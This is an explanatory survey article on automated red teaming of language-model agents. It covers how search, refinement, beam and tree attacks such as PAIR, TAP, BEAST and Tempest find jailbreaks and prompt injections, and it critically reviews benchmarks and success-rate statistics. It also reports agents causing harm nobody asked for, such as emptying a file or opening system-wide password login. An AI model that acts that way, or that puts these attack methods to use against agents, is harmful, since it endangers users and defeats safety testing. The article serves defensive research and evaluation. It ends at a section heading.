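# Search and planning algorithms as automated attackers of language model agents

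## Agents, multi-step exploits and automated red teaming

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to choose and operate software tools on someone's behalf. These tools may search the web, send email, edit files, move money or run commands on a computer, so an agent's failures can do damage directly. Developers try to find those failures before anyone else does. Automated red teaming gives part of that work to a program that proposes inputs, runs the agent on them and scores the results. Many recent attacking programs also search, meaning they use earlier results to choose what to try next. Their methods come from older fields, including computer game playing, evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning.

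### How an agent runs

Most agents run in a loop. The model receives a task and a description of the available tools, writes out its reasoning about what to do, and issues a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input for the next round. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. *ReAct* (2022) described this way of interleaving reasoning with action, using a model that answered questions by consulting Wikipedia through an API.

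The full record of one run is its trajectory. In *T-MAP* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that use tools, the trajectory for a prompt $x$ is

$$h(x) = \{(r_k, a_k, o_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

where $r_k$ is the model's reasoning at step $k$, $a_k$ the tool call, $o_k$ the observation and $K$ the maximum number of steps. Each new piece of reasoning depends on everything before it, so one misleading observation early in a run can change all the later steps.

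### Where the harm comes from

In the simplest case, a user wants an agent to do something harmful. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 such tasks, in categories from fraud to harassment, and gives agents simulated tools to carry them out. Developers train models to refuse these requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Many of the leading models of 2024 complied with a large number of the malicious tasks without any jailbreak, and a jailbreak template written for chatbots needed only minor changes to work on agents.

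In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a page could steer the model even when a human reader could not see it. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the retrieved page in the same form and have no formal way to tell commands from data.

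Harm can also arise without an attacker. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user meant, even though the instructions and environment are harmless. In their leading example, a user wants a restricted account on a computer, which involves editing the remote login settings, and the agent enables password login for the entire system. They exclude slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because more capable models will probably make fewer of them. They look for signs of a deliberate step in the agent's written reasoning, but concede that this test is fragile because a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

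Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller case in *VeriHarm-Bench*. A user asks for a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same material again on a second run. The agent meets the last condition by emptying the source file. On 150 such coding tasks, frontier agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did what the user asked 95% of the time on average, but did so without the designated harm only 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only task variants on which an earlier, weaker agent had already caused the harm, so the 37% measures how far such failures carry over to stronger agents, not how often ordinary requests go wrong.

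An agent's persistent configuration files can have the same effect as a badly worded request. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw keep files that describe the user, the agent's personality and its memories. Users also install "skills", which are files that explain how to operate an outside service. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for innocent-looking versions of these files that would make an agent take a specified harmful action nobody had requested, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. Using simulated tools and trying up to 125 configurations per search, they found such files for 39.2% of 1,590 target actions.

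These routes overlap, and *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds compromised tools and contaminated memory. It also classifies attack routes separately from the harm they cause, because the same injected instruction may leak a file in one setting and trigger an unauthorised payment in another.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

A chatbot can cause harm in a single reply, but an agent usually has to complete several steps correctly and in order. In one AgentHarm task, which asks for a forged passport, the agent must search for a seller, open the seller's page and email an order to the address it finds there. The scoring code checks that all three tools ran in sequence and that the email went to the correct address. A language model judges only whether the wording of the email fits the request. AgentHarm tasks require two to eight different tools, and a later call usually needs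 information that an earlier one returned.

A multi-step exploit is an attack that causes harm only if several turns or tool calls succeed in order. Each step may look harmless on its own. Jones and colleagues explicitly count a sequence of benign-looking steps as an exploit if the steps together produce an unsafe result, and Greshake and colleagues describe injections in which a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. A filter that examines one prompt at a time can miss both.

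An attack can also become less likely to succeed when it has to pass through more components of an agent. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent in which one component describes images in words and another decides what to do. Suppose the attacker corrupts the description in 80% of runs, and the deciding component follows a corrupted description half the time. The attack then succeeds in at most 40% of runs. Each further component can lower that figure, or raise it if the attacker can corrupt that component too.

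Getting past a refusal is only part of a successful attack. *T-MAP* sorts trajectories into four levels: the agent refuses, makes tool calls that fail with an error, completes part of the harmful plan, or completes all of it. One of the comparison methods in the paper reduced refusals to 23.1% across five tool environments, but only 32.5% of its final prompts led to fully realised harm. In the remaining 44% or so, the agent started but hit a bad parameter or a missing permission, or left the plan unfinished. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted all of these as successes. Such a test can also miss successful attacks, because, as Li and colleagues point out, an agent can recognise an attack and still cause the side effect. They therefore score the whole trajectory instead of the closing message.

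### Red teaming and its measures

Red teaming means acting as an adversary to find a system's weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to United States military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In automated red teaming, an attacker, usually built on a language model, proposes attacks on the target agent and learns from the results. A judge scores each attempt. The judge may be code that inspects the environment afterwards (for example, to check whether money left an account), a trained classifier, or a language model that reads the trajectory.

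An attacker that optimises against a judge may produce inputs that fool the judge and achieve nothing else. Careful researchers therefore score their final results with a held-out judge that never guides the search. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that several earlier papers had reported results on the same metric their method optimised.

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a list of $N$ test inputs $x_i$ that all aim at one harmful behaviour $y$:

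$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 if not. This averages over attempts. Someone defending an agent more often wants to know the share of attack goals that an adversary achieves within a stated number of attempts. For $G$ goals and $k$ attempts at each, that is

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_{1\le i\le k} J(\tau_{g,i})$$

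where $J$ is the judge's verdict, 0 or 1, on the trajectory $\tau_{g,i}$ of attempt $i$ at goal $g$. The two quantities can lie far apart. If an attack works in one run out of ten, the first formula gives 10%; the second, with ten independent attempts, gives about 65%. A success rate without the number of attempts is close to meaningless.

Results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, assume a stricter black-box setting for agents, in which the attacker edits some outside content, such as a product listing, and learns only whether the attack worked. They warn that feedback this sparse, a single yes or no at the end of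 a long run, can reduce a search to random guessing.

### Three benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most familiar test of indirect prompt injection against agents that use tools. It simulates an office suite with email and calendar, a team chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which give 629 test cases when every task is paired with every goal in the same environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of combinations as over 900. The attack text is placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, code checks the state of the environment to decide whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack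 the judge too. They also report the share of cases in which at least one of several attacks succeeds, which is close to the rate over $k$ attempts above.

VWA-Adv, from Wu and colleagues, tests web agents that see pages as images as well as text. It contains 200 tasks on classified-ad, shopping and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own content, either by editing one piece of text or by altering one image too slightly for a person to notice. The image attacks can use white-box access to a component of the agent, while the text attacks are black-box. A script checks the final state of the site and, where needed, the agent's answer. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that a good agent could solve without interference, and they start each run on the page that carries the attack. These choices isolate the agent's resistance, but the resulting attack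 success rates (up to 67% in their experiments) don't account for the chance that an agent on the open web never encounters the planted content.

HarmBench tests chat rather than tool use. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving an image, and classifiers decide whether the model's written reply exhibits the behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's main purpose as measuring whether a model reliably refuses under adversarial pressure. A high success rate on HarmBench is therefore evidence about what a model will write, but only indirect evidence about what an agent will do. HarmBench's designers also found that older success rates were fragile, because changing the length of the reply could shift an attack's measured success by up to 30% with the word-matching judges then common.

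### From random characters to adaptive attackers

Automated attack is older than language models. One stormy night in the late 1980s, noise on a telephone line inserted stray characters into a computer scientist's commands, and ordinary programs crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) set out to cause such crashes deliberately in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program named fuzz to produce random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On each fully tested system, between a quarter and a third of the utilities they tested failed, by the simple criterion that a program failed if it crashed or ran forever.

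Later fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop, released in 2013, keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program's code and mutate those further. In adaptive stress testing, a related method, engineers search simulations for likely sequences of events that end in failure.

People first tested language models by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected and released 38,961 attacks on chat models. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the human writer with a language model. It wrote questions for a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line prompt without any feedback, drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). The group then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning,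 with the classifier's score as the reward, and the rate rose above 40% in the most aggressive setting. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because training had settled on one kind of successful question, roughly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Later attackers adapted during an attack. Some used gradients to compute strings of characters to append to a request. Others had a language model read the target's refusal and revise the prompt, sometimes pursuing several revisions at once. By early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had compared 18 methods on 33 chat models and defences, and no method worked on all of them. Wang and colleagues then extended fuzzing to agents with tools, where the attacker controls only part of the environment, not the whole input. OpenAI has also trained an attacker against its own browser agent.

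Agents have since begun to operate the attack toolkits. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks for 68 goals in about three hours against Llama Scout, a mid-sized chat model from 2025. The reported success rate was 85%, with the same language model serving as attacker and judge.

Because attacks can be produced so easily and in such numbers, it is pressing to know whether branching, planning and stored populations of attacks uncover exploits that an equal number of independently generated attempts would miss. Much of the evidence on tree search comes from chat models, where a failed attempt uses one reply rather than a long run of tool calls. A second question is what the reward signal distorts, since an attacker will pursue whatever its judge scores highly, including the word "invisible".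 A third is how success grows with the capability of the model that writes the attacks and with the number of target runs, where each run executes the agent once on one candidate attack.

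## How an attack becomes a search problem, and what sampling without search achieves

Automated attackers write their attacks in different ways, but most repeat the same four steps, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, runs the target on them and scores the results, selects the candidates worth keeping, and updates whatever it uses to write the next batch.

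One of their own attackers works this way against agents that use tools. It searches for text that, when planted in a message or file, makes an agent in AgentDojo pursue the attacker's goal. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads some earlier candidates and their results, then writes new ones. The program plants each new candidate in the environment and runs the agent. A second model, the critic, rates the outcome from 1 to 10, and the attacker also keeps the agent's output as written feedback. The program stores promising candidates in a database and draws a new selection from it to start the next round.

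Other attackers carry out the steps differently, especially the last. A gradient-based attack updates a single string, often swapping one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reinforcement learning attack updates the parameters of the model that writes the attacks, so later attempts build on what it has learned. Human attackers can follow the same steps. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, contestants edited a text, watched the agent's tool calls, kept the versions that worked and tried to improve them. The researchers used the loop to bypass 12 published defences.

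An attacker can also leave steps out. If it only proposes and scores attacks, keeping whatever succeeds, it is doing repeated sampling. If it repeatedly revises a single candidate, it is doing linear refinement. A tree or an archive of attacks takes more effort to build than either, and is worth building only if it finds more successful attacks with the same number of target runs.

### States, actions and rewards

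To plan several moves ahead, an attacker needs a more exact description of its problem. Researchers usually use the Markov decision process from reinforcement learning, which models a series of decisions whose results are partly random. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes the auditing of chat models this way. The state is the conversation so far, plus its opening scenario. The action is the attacker's next message. The transition is the target's reply, which can differ each time, and the reward is a judge's score between 0 and 1. The horizon is the number of turns the attacker may take, which is 12 in the paper's experiments.

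Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, write out the transition for a chat model $\mu$. Let $s$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the attacker's message and $v$ a reply of $n$ tokens. The probability of that reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

$$\Pr(v \mid s, u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(v_i \mid s, u, v_{<i})$$

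Here $v_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before the $i$-th. The new state is the old conversation with the message and the reply added. A black-box attacker that receives only the text of replies can't calculate this product. It can only send the message and observe the reply. With an agent, the transition also includes what the tools do and return.

The reward says how bad things are now, but an attacker also needs to know where a conversation is heading. The value of a state captures this. Jao and Lampinen define the best achievable value as

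$$V^{*}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{u}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]$$

where $r(s)$ is the judge's score at state $s$, $u$ is a possible next message, $s'$ is the state after the target's reply, and the expectation averages over the replies the target might give. The discount $\gamma$, which they set to 0.9, makes a later reward count for less: a score of 1 that arrives five turns from now adds 0.59. An innocent opening question can therefore have a reward of zero and a high value, because of what it makes possible. A second version of the formula replaces the maximum with an average over the messages that the attacker tends to write, since an attacker may never think of the best one.

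This description also separates the route a search takes through the possible conversations from the signal that ranks them. A researcher can change one and hold the other fixed, which is the only clean way to find out what the structure of a search contributes.

Belaire and colleagues give three reasons the problem is hard for standard reinforcement learning: the reward for a successful attack comes only at the end of a long conversation, the attack may take many turns, and the range of possible messages is unlimited. They study chat, but the first two difficulties are at least as serious for agents, because an agent's harmful act may be the last of many tool calls.

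The horizon also depends on who the attacker is. A malicious user can send a new message after each of the agent's replies. An outsider who plants text on a web page acts only once, though the agent may then make twenty tool calls. The outsider's horizon is therefore a single action, and the agent's whole trajectory is one transition, however many steps the exploit takes.

### What the search changes

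Methods called tree search may store quite different things at their nodes. A node may hold one wording of an injected text, as in the AgentDojo attack above, or one wording of a user's request. In CONTRA, the configuration search by Nöther and colleagues mentioned earlier, each node holds a complete set of an agent's files, and a child node differs from its parent in one file. To test a child, the program starts the agent afresh with the new files and lets it run to the end with simulated tools.

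A tree like this records which version came from which, so the attacker can return to a promising earlier version and modify it in another way. Each node is a full attempt that starts from the beginning, so moving down the tree doesn't bring the agent any closer to the harm. Successful configurations in CONTRA had 2.5 changed files on average, which measures how much the search had edited the agent, not how many tool calls the harmful action took.

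In a tree of conversations, each level is a later turn, so a search can plan ahead. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which attacks chat models, stores the attacker's goal and the dialogue so far at each node. The attacker writes several possible next messages, each of which opens a branch, and a branch ends when the attack succeeds or the turns run out. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which works on chat models that also take images, simulates a few more turns before scoring a branch. *COMPASS* (2026) applies this kind of tree to search agents, with an agent state at each node, so the tree covers the steps of a trajectory.

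An attacker can build a family tree of rewordings just by starting new runs of the target, which makes this design practical against almost any agent. For a tree of states, the attacker must be able to return to the middle of an old run.

### A three-stage example

Suppose an exploit requires the agent to read a planted file, then fetch a confidential record, then send that record to an outside address. Each of these three stages succeeds with probability 0.1, and a run stops at the first failure.

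An attacker that makes independent full attempts succeeds with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so it needs 1,000 attempts on average. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 900 fail at the first stage, 90 at the second and 9 at the third, and one succeeds. Each attempt therefore reaches $1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11$ stages on average, for a total of about 1,110 stages.

Now let the attacker save its position after each success and resume from there, as a player reloads a saved game. It needs about ten attempts to pass the first stage, ten more for the second and ten for the third, or 30 in all. That is 37 times cheaper. For $n$ stages that each succeed with probability $p$, the expected numbers of stage attempts are

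$$\text{restarting: } \frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad \text{resuming: } \frac{n}{p}$$

The number of stage attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of stages if it restarts after each failure, but only linearly if it resumes from the stage that failed. With five stages, the totals are 111,110 attempts for restarting and 50 for resuming.

The gain depends entirely on the attacker being able to see progress and to resume from a saved position. If the agent carries on with ordinary work whether or not a stage succeeded, the attacker learns only at the end whether the record went out. It can still save positions, but it can't tell the one good position from the nine useless ones. Whichever it resumes from, a complete path still has one chance in a thousand, so the attacker again needs roughly a thousand full attempts. If progress is visible but the attacker can't resume,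 it may learn that a run reached the third stage, but the next run starts at the first with the same odds as before.

Whether the attacker needs to rewind depends on why each stage's success rate is 0.1. If only one message in ten works, but a message that has worked once will always work again, the attacker can start over, resend the messages that worked, and experiment only with the next one. This takes about 30 runs and 60 stage attempts. If instead the same message works one time in ten because the agent behaves differently from run to run, only a saved state preserves the gain. The sequence of messages found this way is hardly an exploit, because replaying it from the start succeeds only once in a thousand times.

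Real agents lie somewhere in between. Jones and colleagues took 152 instructions that had made a computer-use agent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, do something harmful, and ran each one five more times. The harm recurred in 57.6% of these reruns. A single success is therefore evidence that the wording works, but it is also partly luck, so a search that rewinds should finish by running its attack several times from a clean start.

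### Seeing progress, rewinding and paying for runs

To show progress, a score must distinguish between failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues did not score candidates with the yes-or-no check that decides final success because, like Wang and colleagues, they worried about blind guessing. Log-probability, a common numerical score, did not help them either, so they used the critic's rating and the agent's own output. *T-MAP* divides trajectories into the four levels from refusal to complete harm, so its attacker can rank a run that failed on a bad parameter above one that ended in refusal. Nöther and colleagues get a graded score from a yes-or-no judge model by reading the probability it assigns to "yes", then combine it with a separate safety rating from 1 to 5. Each of these scores can be high for a dead end, and a search that relies on the score will spend its runs there.

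An attacker can easily rewind a chat by deleting the last few turns and sending the target the shorter conversation. In Petri, an auditing tool, one language model (the auditor) plays the user and the environment for another, and it can rewind this way or start again with a new system prompt. Rewinding makes audits harder to score. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a version of Petri without rollback. Its main benefit is that nobody has to decide which branch of an audit to score. Discarded branches also count as attempts, so a success rate that ignores them makes the target look weaker than it is.

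According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), removing turns from an agent's prompt does not undo a file write or a request sent to another computer. Checkpoints of the whole system did restore local files and processes in cases where rewinding the transcript failed. Even then, the server that runs the model may still hold intermediate calculations from earlier text, which it can keep to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left over from an abandoned branch changed a later decision, although the text of that branch was no longer in the request. This happens only when the server keeps a session alive across the rollback, but it means a search may treat an old state as restored when it isn't.

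Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, use a limited form of rewinding against command-line agents. When the agent refuses partway through a job, their program restores the working files to the last successful Git commit, a saved snapshot of the files, and the attacker tries a different strategy. Restoring files cannot undo a sent email, but language models simulate the email, web and cloud tools in these tests, so no real message is sent.

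Simulation solves much of the problem in this way, but it is less realistic. Nöther and colleagues explain that they could not put real tools in a sealed container because many of the skills they tested depend on outside services or physical devices, which a container can neither include nor reset. The ability to rewind mostly helps defenders, because developers can use simulation or checkpoints when they test their own agents, while a criminal attacking somebody else's assistant can use neither.

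Every scheme also needs enough target runs to learn from. Attacks on chat models can use a great many, and GCG, a gradient-based attack, uses about 256,000 queries for one harmful behaviour. Attacks on agents use far fewer. CONTRA stops at 125 configurations, and *T-MAP* gives each method it compares 300 prompts per tool environment. Jones and colleagues cut their experiment on Claude 4.5 Opus to 120 starting points because Opus cost five times as much to run as Haiku. A method that needs hundreds of attempts before its scores become informative may run out of attempts first.

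### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling needs neither visible progress nor rewinding. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once, and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attack that a defender measures at a 1% success rate will therefore very probably succeed at least once in 300 attempts.

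The results in *T-MAP* give a rough check on the formula for agents with tools. *T-MAP* tested attacks on GPT-5-mini in five environments, with 64 combinations of harm type and attack style in each. With one prompt per combination, 1.9% of prompts led to fully realised harm. With 300 independent prompts per environment, or a little under five per combination, at least one prompt succeeded for 10.0% of combinations, and the formula predicts about 9%. In the file-system environment, the single-prompt rate was 7.8%, and the rate with 300 prompts was 31.2%, compared with a predicted 32%. The 1.9% rests on only six successes in 320 prompts, so the match could easily have been less close, but the larger number of attempts is enough to explain the increase.

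The formula holds for one goal with one value of $p$. Applying it to an average of $p$ over goals that differ in difficulty overestimates success. If half the goals have $p = 0.2$ and the other half are impossible, the average is 0.1, and the formula gives 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many attempts are made. The reruns by Jones and colleagues show the same effect. If all 152 instructions had caused harm with probability 57.6% per run, nearly 99% would have done so at least once in five runs. Only 87.5% did, so some instructions must have been much less reliable than others.

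Language models also make sampling less effective because they tend to repeat themselves. Jones and colleagues asked four models for altered instructions, either one at a time or in batches with a stated probability for each suggestion. Instructions requested one at a time overlapped more in wording (0.50, against 0.36 for batches, on a scale where 1 means identical) and usually drew on a narrower range of strategies. Nöther and colleagues also got too little variety, even with settings that make the model's output more random, so they began requesting five different changes at once. If the kind of attack a model usually produces doesn't work on a given goal, $p$ is close to zero, and drawing a thousand more samples from the same model won't help much. This is where a cleverer search could most plausibly help, because it can push the attacker towards other kinds of attack.

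### Linear refinement

The best-known form of linear refinement is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues designed for chat models and described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). An attacking model writes a prompt for a harmful request, the target answers, and a judge scores whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, then writes another prompt and states how it improves on earlier ones. The attacking model keeps a record of all its attempts, but the target sees each prompt on its own.

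Given at most 90 queries for each of 100 harmful behaviours, PAIR succeeded on 88% with the open model Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and 0% with Claude 2. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average. GCG reached 56% on Vicuna with 256,000 queries per behaviour. These results date from 2023 and 2024, the models have long since been replaced, and the same classifier both guided the search and scored the outcome. The results mattered because they showed that a language model that reads refusals could replace a much larger blind search.

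It is less clear how much of this was refinement. Chao and colleagues divided the 90 queries into 30 streams of at most three attempts, so no prompt went through more than two revisions. They found that many short streams generally worked well. In its standard setting, the method that gave refinement its name in this field was thus mostly repeated sampling with a little revision.

Jones and colleagues applied refinement to computer-use agents with AutoElicit, the system they used to study harm from innocent requests. It works in two stages because running such an agent is expensive. In the first, language models write "seeds" for ordinary desktop tasks, such as managing files or changing system settings. Each seed consists of a plausible harm and a slight change to the instruction meant to make that harm more likely. This stage produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks for a few hundred dollars. The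 second stage runs the agent on the altered instruction. One model summarises the trajectory step by step, and another scores it for harm. If the score is too low, the system revises the instruction based on what the agent did, for up to ten rounds. Before each run, three judge models check that the instruction still sounds like an honest request and send it back for repair if it doesn't.

That check requires no target runs, and it seems to help. When Jones and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell from 76.7% to 50.0% on a sample of 30 seeds.

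With GPT-5 making the revisions, the full system drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku on 72.5% of the seeds for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those involving several applications. The figures were 81.6% and 67.8% for OpenAI's Operator, and 85.0% and 86.7% for Claude 4.5 Opus on the smaller sample. For Haiku and Operator, the group kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the reported successes on Haiku and Opus, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

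Between 69% and 86% of the successes, depending on the agent and the tasks, came only after at least one revision, and Jones and colleagues conclude from this that refinement plays a critical role. The figures do not establish that, because an agent behaves differently from run to run, and some of the seeds that failed at first would have succeeded on a later try with no revision. For Haiku on the operating-system tasks, 19 of 109 seeds (17.4%) succeeded on the first run. If every seed had that same chance on every run, ten plain repetitions would have succeeded on 85% of them, more than the 72.5% that refinement achieved. Seeds surely differ, so 85% is an upper limit, and the real figure could lie anywhere between 17.4% and 85%. Running each original seed ten times unchanged would have settled the question.

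The paper's comparison with other methods has a related flaw. It compares AutoElicit's 72.5% with 24.2% and 17.6% for two simpler systems, but the 72.5% is the share of seeds that succeeded within the allowed rounds, while the lower numbers are the shares of single attempts that succeeded. AutoElicit's first-attempt rate of 17.4%, given above, is no better than the rate of either simpler system.

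*T-MAP* includes the control that AutoElicit lacks, since it gave repeated sampling and linear refinement the same budget of 300 prompts in each environment. Refinement, which used the trajectory of the last attempt and an analysis of why it failed, realised the harm in 15.6% of the combinations overall, against 10.0% for repeated sampling with independent prompts. In the email environment refinement reached 15.6% and sampling 3.1%, but in the team-chat environment both reached 10.9%. Feedback from the agent's own run therefore seems to help, although fewer than five prompts for each combination limited what either method could achieve.

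## Beam search and trees with pruning

Linear refinement follows one attack at a time, so a bad early revision can waste every later run. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidate attacks. In each round, it writes $b$ variations on each candidate (the branching factor), runs the target on all of them, scores the results and keeps only the best $w$ (the beam width) for the next round. With $w = 2$ and $b = 3$, an attacker that starts from one prompt writes three variations and keeps two, then writes six variations on those and again keeps two. It stops when an attack works or after $d$ rounds, the depth of the search. Greedy search, which keeps only the best candidate, is beam search with $w = 1$, as *BeamAttack* (2023) points out.

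The largest possible cost is easy to work out. Round $t$ expands at most $w$ candidates, and in the early rounds fewer, because only $b^{t-1}$ exist. If the attacker tests each variation $m$ times, the number of target runs is at most

$$R = m\,b\sum_{t=1}^{d}\min\big(w,\; b^{\,t-1}\big)$$

With $b = 4$, $w = 10$, $d = 10$ and one test per variation, the search takes 4 runs in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, for a total of 340. Without pruning, it would take about 1.4 million.

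### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

The best-known attack of this kind is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which targets chat models. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced it by adding branches to PAIR. An attacking model writes four revisions of each surviving prompt, and TAP prunes them in two stages. First, an evaluator model discards revisions that no longer match the attacker's goal, and TAP sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores. The search ends when an answer scores 10.

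TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of 50 harmful requests, using 28.8 queries on average, while PAIR succeeded on 60% and used 39.6. The margin was wider on Claude 3 Opus (60% for TAP and 24% for PAIR), but TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR. On Llama 2, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests. GPT-4 was the evaluator and also judged which attacks succeeded, though human labels gave similar results.

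Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of TAP and attacked GPT-4 Turbo with what was left:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

The off-topic check cut the number of queries by more than half. It also raised the success rate, because without it off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the beam. A filter that works without running the target should help even more against agents, where each run is expensive.

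Mehrotra and colleagues take the last row as evidence that branching is crucial, but the unbranched version was handicapped by very short chains. It failed on 52% of requests, and each of those must have gone through all 40 repetitions. Since the average over all requests was 33.1 queries, the failed requests can have averaged no more than 64 queries, or 1.6 per repetition, although each repetition allowed ten revisions. The off-topic check is probably the reason. With only one branch, a single off-topic prompt ends the repetition, whereas a tree can continue from that prompt's siblings. The experiment therefore shows that a tree beats many very short chains, but it is weak evidence about how a tree compares with long ones.

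Beam search can also build an attack one token at a time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes BEAST, in which each node is an unfinished string of tokens that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The program keeps $k_1$ strings. For each, it draws $k_2$ next tokens from those to which the target model assigns high probability, which keeps the text fairly readable. It scores all $k_1 \times k_2$ longer strings by how probable they make a compliant opening to the reply, and keeps the best $k_1$. According to *ADAPT* (2026), the method is fast because it needs no gradients and because a single pass through the model both scores a string and supplies the probabilities for its next token.

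With one minute per request on a single graphics processor, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests against the small open chat model Vicuna-7B, compared with 46% for the best rival method. Its success rate was 66% with ten seconds per request and 98% with 2.65 minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues judged success by checking five replies for stock refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. The attack also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

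### A beam over conversation turns

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) applies beam search to whole conversations with chat models. (An earlier version was called Siege. An AI system, Zochi, did the research and wrote the paper, and people checked the code and results.) Each node is a partial conversation. At every turn, the attacking model writes several possible next messages for each surviving conversation, and a judge scores each of the target's replies from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The program ranks conversations by the sum of their scores, so a conversation in which the target has already partly complied stays in the beam. It also passes useful concessions from one branch to the others.

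Tempest succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful requests against GPT-4, with at most five turns per conversation. GOAT, an attacker that holds one conversation and starts over if it fails, succeeded on 46.6% with one attempt and 87.9% with ten.

Zhou and Arel also say that Tempest needs fewer queries than GOAT, 48.2 on average against 60. But the figure of 60 includes all ten GOAT attempts, even when the first one works. If GOAT stopped at its first success, it would use 6 queries on 46.6% of the requests and at most 60 on the others, for an average of no more than 35. Tempest succeeded more often, but there is no evidence that it needed fewer queries.

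When they varied the number of branches, success against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five, which they present as validation of searching in parallel. But five branches also send several times as many messages. Five independent conversations, each with a 41% chance, would succeed on 93% of requests if all requests were equally hard. Some requests are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower. For GOAT's ten attempts, the same formula predicts 99.8%, but the actual success rate was 87.9%. The tree therefore probably improves on plain repetition, but by much less than the 56-point difference between one branch and five.

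Later work has kept the basic design. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) applies the same expansion and pruning to much larger models, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* prunes its dialogue trees at every turn while training an attacker on them.

### Beam search against agents

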